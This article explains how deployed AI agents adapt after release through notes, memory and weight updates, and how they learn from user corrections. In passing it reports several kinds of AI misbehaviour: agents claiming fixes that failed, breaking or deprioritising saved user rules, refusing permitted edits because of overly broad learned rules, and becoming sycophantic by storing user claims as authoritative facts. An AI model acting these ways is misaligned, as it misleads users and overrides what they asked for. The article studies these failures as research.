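# How deployed AI agents adapt without retraining: learning from user corrections, failures and changing environments

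## What changes and what stays fixed when an agent adapts

An AI agent is a system in which a model pursues a task by repeatedly observing a situation, acting through tools and seeing the result. A coding agent, for example, opens a software project's files, edits them, runs the project's tests and reads the error messages. In the agents of 2025 and 2026, the model is usually a large language model, a program that reads text and produces more text. Its developer has normally finished training it before the agent goes into use. The agent may still behave differently after a month of use than on its first day, because it has kept notes, rules or records of past attempts, or because small updates have changed the model while it worked. Researchers call this test-time learning, continual learning or self-evolution, depending on their field, and adaptation is the broadest term.

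### How developers build and train an agent

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, had 175 billion of them. Training begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next word in a huge collection of text and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands for a single task. For agents, they usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the actions from high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer then stops training and releases the model with its weights frozen.

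The model alone can only produce text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the context and carries out the actions the model requests. The context is everything the model reads before it acts, including instructions, notes from earlier work and the conversation so far. If the model writes "run the tests", for example, the harness runs them and adds the result to the context, and the model produces its next step. One continuous run of this kind is a session. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with its observations, actions and outcome. When a session ends, the harness clears the context, and anything unsaved is lost.

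An agent that saves nothing has a static policy. It begins every task with the same weights and starting context, so it is just as likely to repeat a mistake as it was to make it the first time. *EvoTest* (2025), which proposes agents that revise themselves between attempts, describes most current agents as static, with configurations that people design by hand and fix at deployment. That description fits agents in 2026 less well, at least for coding agents. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, carries knowledge from one session to the next through instruction files that the user writes and notes that the agent writes for itself, according to its manual page on memory, *How Claude remembers your project*.

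### The two routes from experience to behaviour

A policy, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, is a rule that assigns a probability to every action open to the agent. For a language-model agent it has the form

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid c)$$

which is the probability of action $a$ given the context $c$, under the weights $\theta$. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) draw the consequence in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*: for a fixed architecture, past experience can influence later behaviour only by changing $c$ or by changing $\theta$. A saved note changes $c$. So does a record of an old attempt that the harness places in front of the model before a new one. The model's weights stay as they were and its behaviour shifts because it is reading something different, which is in-context learning. Changing $\theta$ takes further training, often of a LoRA adapter, a small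 set of extra weights that an algorithm can train while the main model stays fixed. A note needs no training but takes up room in the context, and a weight update has the opposite properties.

Much current work covers only the context route. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a large benchmark of office-style tasks done alongside people, keeps the weights frozen and carries over only the harness's reusable state between tasks.

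An agent's architecture does not have to stay fixed. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists four parts of an agent that experience can change: the model, the context, the tools and the architecture, meaning the control flow that links the steps or several agents. Most changes to tools still reach the model through $c$, since the model reads a new tool's description and later its output. But the harness can also act after the model has chosen an action. For example, Claude Code lets a user install a hook, a small script that runs before a tool does and can block it. The hook changes what the agent does without changing $\pi_\theta(a \mid c)$.

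### One loop, one repository

Suppose a script generates some of the files in a team's code repository from a short specification, overwriting them each time it runs. A developer asks a coding agent to rename a field. The agent renames it in a generated file, runs the tests and reports success. The developer replies that nobody should edit generated files, and that the agent should change the specification and run the script again. Whether the agent behaves differently next week depends on what happens to that reply.

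The agent acts first, and its actions determine what there is to learn from. In this example, the trajectory contains the search for the field, the edit, the passing tests and the report.

The agent then receives a feedback signal, which is any information about how well the action went. Gao and colleagues note that the signal may be a number or text, and may come from outside the agent or from within it, as with the model's own confidence. In the repository, the two available signals conflict. The tests passed, and only the developer's message shows that the edit was wrong.

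Next comes interpretation. The developer's sentence is compatible with several rules: leave this one file alone, leave everything in its folder alone, leave alone any file whose first line marks it as generated, or ask before touching anything unfamiliar. The narrowest of these rules fails as soon as another generated file turns up, and the broadest slows down ordinary work. Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-TTL*, separate this step from acting in a useful way. They distinguish the actor policy, which chooses actions within an attempt, from the self-improvement policy, which turns the history of attempts into a new actor policy:

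$$\pi_{k+1} = f(\pi_k, \mathcal{H}_k)$$

where $\mathcal{H}_k$ is the collection of trajectories up to attempt $k$. Most existing systems, they argue, write $f$ by hand, for example as a fixed prompt asking a general-purpose model to reflect on what went wrong. An agent may therefore be excellent at programming and poor at drawing lessons from its programming.

The agent then saves something or fails to. It might write one line in a notes file, store the whole trajectory, or write a script that checks for the generated-file marker. A system that updates weights runs a training step instead.

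Saved material can affect later work only if the harness loads it. At the start of every conversation, Claude Code loads its instruction files and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own notes, so a rule on line 300 of the notes is missing from the starting context even though it is saved on disk. Even a loaded rule only makes compliance more likely. Anthropic describes both kinds of memory as "context, not enforced configuration" and tells users who need a guarantee to use the blocking hook.

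The last step, which is easy to leave out, is to check whether the saved material helped. In *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents work in a cycle of three turns: they read the task and the current collection of skills (written instructions for recurring work), carry out the task, then reflect on the evaluator's feedback and create or revise skills. Every revision is available for the next task. Lou and colleagues are more cautious, but only in the preparatory phase, when they search for a better reflection prompt. A candidate prompt replaces the current one only if it scores better on a separate set of validation tasks. A developer's repository rarely comes with such a set, so in ordinary use the check is often just a person noticing that the agent has repeated a mistake, such as editing a generated file.

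### How long a lesson lasts and whom it reaches

If the agent reverts its edit and changes the specification instead, it has adapted within the session, using only the correction in its context. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this intra-test-time evolution, a term that also covers methods that update weights partway through a hard problem. For adaptation across sessions, or inter-test-time evolution, something must persist after the context is cleared and be available in a later task.

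Where an instruction is stored determines which users and projects it affects. In the 2025 version of its manual, Anthropic distinguishes between instructions that an IT department sets for a whole organisation, instructions that a team shares through the project's repository, and a user's own file. The automatic notes belong to one repository. If the agent writes the rule about generated files there, the rule will help with later tasks in that repository. If the developer puts the rule in the team's shared file, every colleague's agent will also start with it, even if it is badly worded.

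An agent can adapt by updating weights as well as notes. Updating a LoRA adapter from the agent's own work in one repository counts as adaptation because, as Mirtaheri and colleagues stress, the base model stays unchanged for every other deployment. They list three other features of adaptation: each task both counts towards the agent's performance and supplies experience, saved state persists from task to task, and the agent learns only from its own attempts and the environment's feedback, with no stronger model to copy. The last condition suits controlled experiments better than offices, where a user's correction is often the best signal available. A company that collects conversations from thousands of customers, filters them and trains its next model on them is retraining, even though the data also comes from use.

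Gao and colleagues distinguish self-evolving agents from ordinary training by who controls the changes. In ordinary training, engineers curate the data and schedule the updates, while a self-evolving agent changes itself in response to its own trajectories. They also require that the change have a lasting effect on the policy, which would exclude an agent that follows a correction for an hour and then loses it. They accept that full autonomy is an aspiration and place existing systems along a range of autonomy. Some systems will still be hard to classify, such as a service that retrained one shared adapter every night on all its users' sessions. It would update automatically like an adapting agent, but each update would reach every user, like a new release.

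### What offline training has that adaptation lacks

In offline training, before release, developers control the data. They can remove duplicates, discard poor examples and balance the mix of subjects. An adapting agent learns from whatever work arrives, in the order it arrives, so a user's single offhand remark can become a standing rule.

A developer can test a finished model's ability and safety before any customer uses it, and every customer then gets the model that passed. Once agents adapt, each deployment starts to differ from what the developer tested. Agents working in ten thousand repositories may write ten thousand different sets of notes, and the developer has not tested the model with any of them. The user becomes responsible for reviewing the notes, but may not know that the agent wrote any.

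Mistakes are easier to undo when an agent adapts through notes than through changes to its weights, because a team can read the file, find the bad line and delete it. Removing a LoRA adapter restores the original model exactly, but it also removes the useful lessons. Removing a single lesson from a model's weights is difficult enough to have its own research fields, which Gao and colleagues describe as model editing and unlearning. None of these methods reverses what the agent has already done because of a wrong lesson, such as releasing faulty code to customers.

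### Earlier machines that adjusted themselves

Engineers met the same problem in aircraft long before language models existed. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the idea to a 1957 definition by Drenick and Shahbender: an adaptive control system monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters in the direction of better performance. High-performance aircraft fly under widely varying conditions, and an autopilot with constant settings works well in only a small part of that range. In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues proposed what became known as the MIT rule,

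$$\dot{\theta} = -k\, e\, \nabla_\theta e$$

in which $e$ is the gap between what the aircraft does and what a reference design would do, $\theta$ is a controller setting, and $k$ sets the speed of adjustment. The rule keeps moving the setting in whichever direction shrinks the squared error. An ordinary control loop flies the aircraft while this slower outer loop retunes it.

The rule could make the system unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged well behind the measured error. Over the next two decades, control theorists built adjustment rules that they could prove were stable, but in the early 1980s they found that these too could fail under outside disturbances or when the real machine had dynamics missing from the model. Feldbaum pointed out in 1960 that a controller facing an uncertain system must both probe the system to learn about it and act cautiously to keep it steady. Too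 much of either makes control worse. A coding agent has to open unfamiliar folders to learn how the files in them are produced, but it can break the build if it experiments too freely.

Meta-reinforcement learning moved the adjustment rule into the learner. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, on many randomly drawn problems. The network kept its state across episodes of the same problem and was trained to maximize its total reward over all of them, which encouraged it to explore early and use what it had learned later. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as learning at two speeds, with the weights changing slowly, once per batch of episodes, and the internal state changing quickly. After training, the network could adapt to a new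 problem through its state alone. On a gambling problem with five slot machines and ten pulls, it collected 6.7 points on average, against 6.6 for a classical method designed for such problems. With fifty machines and 500 pulls, it collected 438.9 points, against 463.7 for the classical method.

In computer vision, researchers began updating the weights themselves during use. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapted an image classifier to blurred or noisy pictures unlike those in its training set. New pictures arrive without labels, so the classifier trained on a side task that needs none, predicting whether a picture had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The standard version made ten small weight updates on this task before classifying each picture, then discarded them. The online version made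 one update per picture and kept it, and on many kinds of corruption its accuracy was still rising towards the end of a stream of 50,000 pictures. Whether updates are kept also distinguishes adaptation across sessions from adaptation within one.

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) dropped the side task. Its method adjusts less than 1% of the model's weights to make predictions on the incoming pictures more confident (lower in entropy). On a standard set of corrupted photographs, its error rate was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a simpler method that only recalculated the statistics the network uses to normalise its inputs. But an update can raise confidence in wrong answers as easily as in right ones. Adapting a model trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. An agent that judges its own work without outside evidence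 runs a similar risk.

GPT-3 brought fast adaptation to language. Brown and colleagues placed examples of a task in the model's context, usually between 10 and 100, and asked for the next answer without updating any weights. On a set of trivia questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The researchers described this in-context learning as the inner loop of a process whose outer loop is pre-training, much like the slot-machine player's fast state and slow weights. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. Either way, the effect lasts only while the examples are in the context, so an agent's memory saves them, or a summary of them, and puts them back.

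### Telling learning apart from ability

An agent may score high on a series of tasks because it adapted or because its model was already good at them. Evaluators distinguish the two with a timing rule and a comparison.

The timing rule is test-then-train scoring, also known as prequential evaluation, in which the evaluator scores the agent on each task before the agent may learn from it. Mirtaheri and colleagues let their agent make 16 parallel attempts at each new task, all with the same context and weights. Only these attempts count toward the main score, although further rounds at the same task can add experience. The result on the seventh task thus reflects lessons from the first six. Lou and colleagues instead have their agents repeat the same task three or six times, reset the environment each time, and count later attempts more heavily in the score. Their measure captures how fast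 an agent improves at a task it has already tried.

The comparison is with a reset baseline: the same agent on the same tasks, with everything it saved wiped before each one. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, define the gain on task $t$ as

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{stateful}} - r_t^{\text{stateless}}$$

where the first term is the agent's score with its accumulated experience and the second its score without. Whatever makes a task easy or hard for that agent affects both terms and drops out.

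Two hypothetical coding agents work through the same five tasks. Each task's score is the share of hidden tests that the agent's code passes.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, notes kept | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Agent A, reset | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Agent B, notes kept | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.44 |
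| Agent B, reset | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.22 |

Agent A scores twice as high as Agent B, and its scores rise from task to task because the later tasks are easier. They rise just as much when its notes are wiped, so its gain is zero. Agent B is the weaker programmer but has a gain of 0.22. Asawa and colleagues also divide the gain by the room for improvement, which is the maximum score minus the reset score. For Agent B this is 0.22 / 0.78, or about 28% of the possible gain.

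Real agents can also score higher on one kind of task but gain less from experience there. With the model GPT-5.3-Codex, Guan and colleagues measured an average score of 0.723 on office tasks when the agent kept its experience and 0.718 when it started afresh each time. On healthcare tasks, the scores were 0.614 and 0.379. Keeping experience therefore added 0.235 on healthcare tasks but only 0.005 on office tasks, which the scores with experience don't show on their own.

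A small gain may be noise, because language models give different answers on different runs, and the order of the tasks can also affect the result. Asawa and colleagues therefore average over five runs, which may present the tasks in different orders. Gain also depends on the baseline. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) compares every learning method with one shared control, the mean of five runs of a common configuration without memory. This takes fewer runs than a separate control for each method and gives them all the same baseline, but a method with better-written instructions would show a gain even if it remembered nothing. Comparing each agent with a reset version of itself avoids this problem.

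To test the rule about generated files, an evaluator would need later tasks in which editing a generated file is a tempting shortcut, and would count how often the agent takes it with and without its notes. The series should also include tasks with files that only look generated, where a hand edit is correct. An agent that had saved too broad a rule would do worse on these tasks with its notes than without them.

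## Learning from user corrections

An agent can learn things from a user's correction that no test checks, such as which files a team generates by script. But the correction is usually one sentence about one case, and the agent has to apply it to cases the user never mentioned. The agent may miss that the message is a correction, misread what was wrong, save a rule that is too broad, or save a good rule and then fail to apply it.

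Storing corrections for a frozen model goes back at least to MemPrompt, which Madaan, Tandon and colleagues built around GPT-3 in 2022. When GPT-3 misunderstood a request, the user explained what they had meant. MemPrompt stored the explanation and added it to the model's context when a similar request came up. DROC (2023) used a language model to extract reusable knowledge from people's verbal corrections to a robot arm, then retrieved that knowledge in similar situations. "Yell At Your Robot" (2024) let a spoken remark such as "move a bit to the left" override the robot's plan immediately, and later trained the planner on the collected remarks.

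### Noticing that the user is correcting

A user's message after an agent's work may be a correction, an instruction for the next step, or an answer to the agent's question. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, counts four reactions as pushback: the user says the agent got something wrong, refuses or reverts its work, interrupts it, or changes the approach because of what it did. A question that doubts one of the agent's choices counts, but supplying information the agent could not have had does not. Whether a message is a correction depends on what the agent had just done as well as on the user's words. For example, "Nobody should edit generated files" is a correction when the agent has just edited one, but would be an ordinary instruction at the start of a session.

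In real sessions, users push back in different ways. In *SWE-chat* (2026), one user pointed out an available data field that the agent had overlooked, another reverted its committed work and asked for a different approach, and a third sent a screenshot showing that a feature was still broken after the agent had reported fixing it. *SWE-Together* (2026) separates corrections, which assert that the work is wrong or incomplete, from nudges, which only imply doubt, and gives nudges less weight.

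Keywords can identify some user corrections. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes a system that looks for words such as "wrong", "actually" and "instead", and asks a language model when the keywords are inconclusive. Its example of an easily missed correction is "Oh, and include the USD symbol next to monetary amounts", which sounds like an afterthought.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 chatbot conversations to measure how common feedback is and how well a model detects it. In the conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday chatbot use, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Most of it was negative. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, found only 36% of the feedback in the labelled conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged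 contained none. Newer models should do better, but part of the difficulty is that the messages are hard to classify. Two human annotators' agreement on the exact type of feedback was only 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### What each signal reveals

Users correct agents with actions as well as words. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls feedback explicit when the user gives it to judge the output, by writing a comment or clicking "dislike". Implicit feedback is behaviour with another purpose, such as copying an answer or closing the session. These signals differ mainly in how much the agent has to guess about what the user wanted.

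| Signal | In the repository | What the agent can infer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | "Change the specification and run the script" | The wrong action and the right one | How far the rule reaches |
| Edit to the output | The developer undoes the hand edit and changes the specification | The exact result the developer wants | The reason for the change |
| Rejection or rephrasing | The developer reverts the commit, or repeats the request in other words | Something was wrong | Which part, and what to do instead |
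| Silence | The developer closes the session | Very little | Whether the developer approved, did not look, or gave up |

Praise is also a poor guide. Liu and colleagues found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In LMSYS, a collection of conversations in which people mostly test models, many of the users who gave praise were trying to get around the model's safety rules and praised it for going along. An agent that repeated whatever earned praise would learn to go along with such attempts.

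The same researchers also tried to learn from negative feedback. They had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers using the user's comment, then trained on the rewrites. This helped on a set of short, human-written questions but not on longer, more complex ones. They concluded that natural feedback is a noisy learning signal.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that much of the apparent noise comes from the judges. They planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail, and asked two models to improve the answers with and without a simulated user's comment. The comment raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of issues resolved from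 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller. In the real cases where only the revision made with feedback had resolved the issue, a strong judge model shown both revisions preferred that one only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

The result from planted errors is more reliable than the one from real conversations, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. For the real conversations, they scored whether a revision addressed the user's comment, which favours revisions written with access to that comment, and human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic scores. Both groups also studied better answers to the same request. An agent with memory has to apply the comment to a different request later, which is harder.

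### How far a rule should reach

Of the rules that fit the developer's reply about generated files, the first one below is too narrow and the second too broad, as two later tasks show:

| Saved rule | Task in another generated file | Task in a hand-written file in the same folder |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not edit `user_model.py`" | Edits it by hand, and the script later overwrites the change | Edits it, correctly |
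| "Never edit files in `models/`" | Leaves it alone, but does not know to run the script | Refuses, or asks a needless question |
| "If a file's first line marks it as generated, change the specification and run the script" | Changes the specification | Edits it, correctly |

The third rule includes the condition that made the original edit wrong and the action to take instead. It still needs a limit on where it applies, because another team may generate its files once and then maintain them by hand.

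Corrections also differ in how long they should apply. *MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system for agents, sorts them into those for the current task only, those for one kind of situation and those that apply long term, and it does not store the first kind. An instruction such as "Skip the tests this time, I'm in a hurry" should be forgotten when the session ends. The system in *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves a rule inactive if its meaning or scope remains unclear.

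Many corrections do not apply to everyone. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a model whether negative comments from real conversations should apply to all future users with the same question, it answered yes for 47.9% of them. In their example of one that should not, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That comment may help an agent that gives the same person recipes again, but it should not go into a shared file.

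An agent that learns broad rules can perform worse than one with no memory. In one scenario, Vahdat and Vaezipoor test whether an agent extends a lesson to a case where it does harm. The agent without memory scored full marks, while three of the team's four earlier memory designs scored zero. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), which tests whether personal agents learn how a user likes to work with them, reports a milder version of the problem. Memory kept in files improved the agents' choices, but they still applied preferences in the wrong contexts. A test that only measures whether an agent recalls a preference will miss this error, and *OP-Bench* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks of personalised agents for this reason.

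### PRELUDE and CIPHER: learning from edits

When a user edits a draft without comment, the agent has to work out both the preference and its scope. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, turned this into a formal problem called PRELUDE. In each round $t$ the user presents a context $x_t$, such as an article to summarise. The agent infers a preference $f_t$ in words, using the earlier rounds, and writes a response $y_t$. The user has a real preference $f_t^\star$ that the agent cannot see, and edits the response into $y'_t$ accordingly. A user who is content changes nothing, so $y'_t = y_t$. The cost of the round is the edit distance

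$$c_t = \Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t, y'_t),$$

the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) that turns one text into the other. The agent's aim is to keep the total $\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$ low over all $T$ rounds. There is no separate training phase, since every use of the agent both incurs a cost and supplies something to learn from.

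CIPHER is their algorithm for this problem. It starts with an empty history and leaves the model's weights alone. In each round it takes these steps:

1. It converts the context into a vector $\phi(x_t)$, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and finds the $k$ most similar past contexts.
2. It retrieves the preferences stored with them. If $k$ is greater than 1, a language model merges them into one preference $f_t$.
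3. The agent writes $y_t$ with $f_t$ in its context, and the user edits the result.
4. If the cost is at most a small tolerance $\delta$, CIPHER accepts the preference it used, setting $\tilde f_t = f_t$. If the cost is higher, it asks the language model for a new description $\tilde f_t$ that best explains the edits.
5. It adds the pair $(\phi(x_t), \tilde f_t)$ to the history.

If the user barely changes the draft because the agent has already followed the right preference, a model using only the edits would wrongly infer that the user has no preference. The tolerance prevents this error.

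Suppose our developer also has an agent write commit messages, which describe a code change to colleagues, and release notes for customers. The agent drafts "Renamed the field user_name to login", and the developer changes it to "Rename user_name to login". If we count whole words for simplicity, the developer made one substitution and two deletions, an edit distance of 3. The table follows three hypothetical agents through six rounds. One learns nothing, one applies the preference from round 1 to everything, and one works like CIPHER with $k = 1$ and $\delta = 2$.

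| Round | Text | No learning | One preference for everything | Nearest preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commit message | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Release note | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | Commit message | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Release note | 10 | 18 | 2 |
| 5 | Commit message | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Release note | 10 | 18 | 2 |
| Total | | 39 | 57 | 25 |

After round 1, both learning agents have inferred the preference "short, written as a command". This suits commit messages but not release notes, so in round 2 the user has to correct more words in their drafts than in the draft from the agent that learned nothing. The third agent then infers a separate preference for release notes and retrieves it in rounds 4 and 6. It never fixes the last two words, because two corrected words are within its tolerance.

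Gao, Taymanov and colleagues found the same pattern in 200-round experiments. GPT-4 played both the agent and the user, whose hidden preferences depended on the source of the text. For example, the user preferred bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a children's story for news articles. The total edit costs, averaged over three runs, were as follows.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
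| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference, inferred from the first rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five most similar past edits placed in the context | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, five nearest preferences | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

On summaries, the user edited more when the agent learned a single preference for every kind of text than when it learned nothing. Compared with no learning, CIPHER reduced editing by about a third on summaries and two thirds on emails, but the user still edited much more than when the agent was given the true preference. On summaries, the preference CIPHER inferred was closer to the correct one than to any of the other four in 48% of rounds, against 20% by chance.

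The simulated user edited only to impose a fixed style. A real developer also edits to correct facts, and an agent that interprets a factual correction as a matter of taste will save a false preference. In a small test with people, three participants edited 20 texts to match an assigned preference, without knowing which method had produced each one. They left 60% of CIPHER's texts unchanged, compared with 76.7% of those written with the true preference.

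### Getting the agent to follow the rule

Zhou and colleagues measured how often agents obey corrections they already have. They built 19 tasks from two months of one developer's sessions with coding agents. The tasks included 29 checks, each for a preference the developer had stated before. Six models satisfied 31.6% of the checks without any rules and 55.0% with all the rules in their context. Showing them only the relevant rules gave about the same result, 54.0%. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it in the finished work. Others recognised the preference but put completing the task first.

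Wording seems to account for part of the gap. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system rewrites each correction as a short command and attaches it to the step at which it would have prevented the mistake. They tested it on 71 scenarios in which a user corrects the agent's work on one company and then asks about another. The final version followed the correction 95% of the time, compared with 55% for a system that retrieved raw pieces of old conversations and 10% for an agent without memory. Adding a one-sentence reason to each command never helped and sometimes lowered compliance slightly. They suggest that a model given a reason may evaluate it and override the rule. However, they built both the system and the test, and they changed several things at once between versions, so the 95% does not isolate the effect of wording.

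A program can also check whether the agent follows a rule. TellOnce writes such checks where it can and, before using them, tests them on made-up examples that comply with the rule, break it or fall outside it. For generated files, a check could look for the marker in every changed file and confirm that the specification had changed too. If the agent breaks the rule, the system can block the action or ask for a revision. In the test on the developer's preferences, rules with explicit checks reached 70.1%.

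The fuller experiments used simulated users, who corrected agents on one set of tasks and then gave no corrections on a second set. On the ClawArena benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol violated at least one preference in 100% of rounds without memory, 55.5% with the relevant rules as text and 39.2% with the whole system. Its task score barely changed, from 77.8 to 78.5. On travel-planning tasks, text alone accounted for most of the improvement. Violations fell from 56.2% to 14.1% with text and to 12.6% with checks.

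### When instructions or users conflict

A user's new instruction may contradict a rule the agent learned from that user earlier. TellOnce tells the agent to follow current instructions over learned rules, and it deletes an old requirement only if the user explicitly retracts it. So if a developer says "just patch the generated file, we're retiring the script today", the agent patches the file and the general rule remains stored. Deciding whether such a message is an exception or a lasting change is part of the wider problem of drift.

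Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions and varied only how the instructions were delivered. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first one between 72% and 95% of the time. An agent that adds each new rule at the bottom of its notes and keeps the old version would therefore often follow the old one. Replacing the old rule is safer than adding a contradictory one below it.

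When users' corrections conflict, an agent needs a rule for choosing between them. Without one, according to *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a model may favour whoever writes most assertively or whichever role appears most often. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system stores every user's version and chooses between them at the time of use. Users who have stated a preference get their own version. For anyone else, the system applies the version supported by a majority of corrections, or none if there is no majority. This works for personal preferences, such as which revenue figure an analyst wants to see. But two developers who disagree about generated files in a shared repository can't both have their way, and a majority of corrections may only show who complains more. *Harness-MU* (2026) instead prioritises the goals of the users with the highest authority, which suits a company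 with a clear hierarchy.

### Experiments with real and simulated users

*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies with real people. Thirty participants each completed 20 tasks with an agent. Fifteen doctoral students in computer science had it write abstracts for research papers, and fifteen people with experience in data analysis had it make charts. Participants could send messages, edit the agent's files and plan directly, and change the criteria a model used to grade the work. In each group, five people worked with an agent that saved notes and skills from their feedback, five with one that updated its weights, and five with one that did not adapt.

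The researchers scored the agent's first draft on each task, before the user commented on it, against the criteria in place at the end of the session. The baseline was an agent that did the same tasks without adapting. The last column of the table gives the score of the final version, after the user's help.

| Task and method | Without adaptation | With adaptation | After the user's help |
|---|---|---|---|
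| Abstracts, notes | 81.7 | 85.4 | 89.5 |
| Abstracts, weight updates | 82.8 | 86.5 | 91.1 |
| Charts, notes | 77.0 | 86.9 | 95.0 |
| Charts, weight updates | 69.0 | 81.1 | 93.8 |

The adapted agents kept a lead of 2.2 to 5.0 points on 30 further tasks of the same kinds, with no more feedback. For abstracts, they learned over 70% of users' preferences for terminology and surface form, but only 42% to 43% of their preferences for how to frame the problem and fit the text to its context. Conventions are easier to write as rules than judgements about a particular paper. Each group had only five people, and a model did the grading, so the differences between groups are less certain than the gains within them.

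The study also found that most of the benefit of the notes depended on what users did outside the chat box. Using the sessions without adaptation, it compared notes built from all user actions with notes built from messages alone. Notes based on all actions raised the score for abstracts from 80.8 to 84.9 and the score for charts from 66.4 to 75.6. Notes based only on messages raised the scores to 81.9 and 68.0.

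Memory can also save users time. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), 19 participants solved problems over three sessions, with and without agent memory. By the third session, conversations took 6 turns with memory and 10 without in one comparison, and 4 with memory and 8 without in another. Participants found the memory less helpful when the subject changed between sessions, and less effective than restating their preferences.

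With simulated users, researchers can test more systems. *MemoryBench* covers 11 datasets in two languages, with tasks that include legal and academic writing. A language model plays the user and comments on answers to training tasks, and the evaluators then score the system on separate test tasks. Memory usually helped the small model Qwen3-8B, but the model did best without it on tasks with short inputs and long outputs. None of the three specialised memory systems consistently beat a plain search through the raw feedback. Ai and colleagues suggest that these systems treat all text as facts to recall. Such a system would store "The user wants shorter summaries" as a fact about the user rather than as an instruction to write shorter summaries.

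### Does learning from users teach flattery?

Users can be wrong, and many like to hear that they are right. An agent that learns from their reactions may therefore learn to please them instead of doing good work. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to favour the user's approval over accuracy.

Personal context seems to make models more sycophantic. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of interactions from each of 38 users and gave them to several models. Excessive agreement rose most when the context was a profile summarising what the model remembered about the user, with a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable after synthetic conversations unrelated to the user, so the cause isn't always something learned about a person. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports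 that memory systems may increase sycophancy from one session to the next.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tracked whether agents saved a user's claim in their notes and relied on it later. In one of their 1,600 tasks, a user who advises people on tidying insists that throwing belongings away is never right. In a new session, the user asks for a guide for clients with cluttered rooms without mentioning the claim, so the agent can know about it only from its notes. Across 16 models and two agent systems, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. Some of that gap may reflect which claims agents choose to save, but it was still 28.4 points when the researchers compared runs of the same task.

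In 38.8% of runs, the agent also recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, and in 25.0% it left out that the claim came from the user. For example, it may record "The user thinks decluttering erases history" as a principle of good tidying. Newer models failed much less often. With one agent system, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. Among the newest models, however, a saved claim still raised the failure rate from 16.8% to 40.8%.

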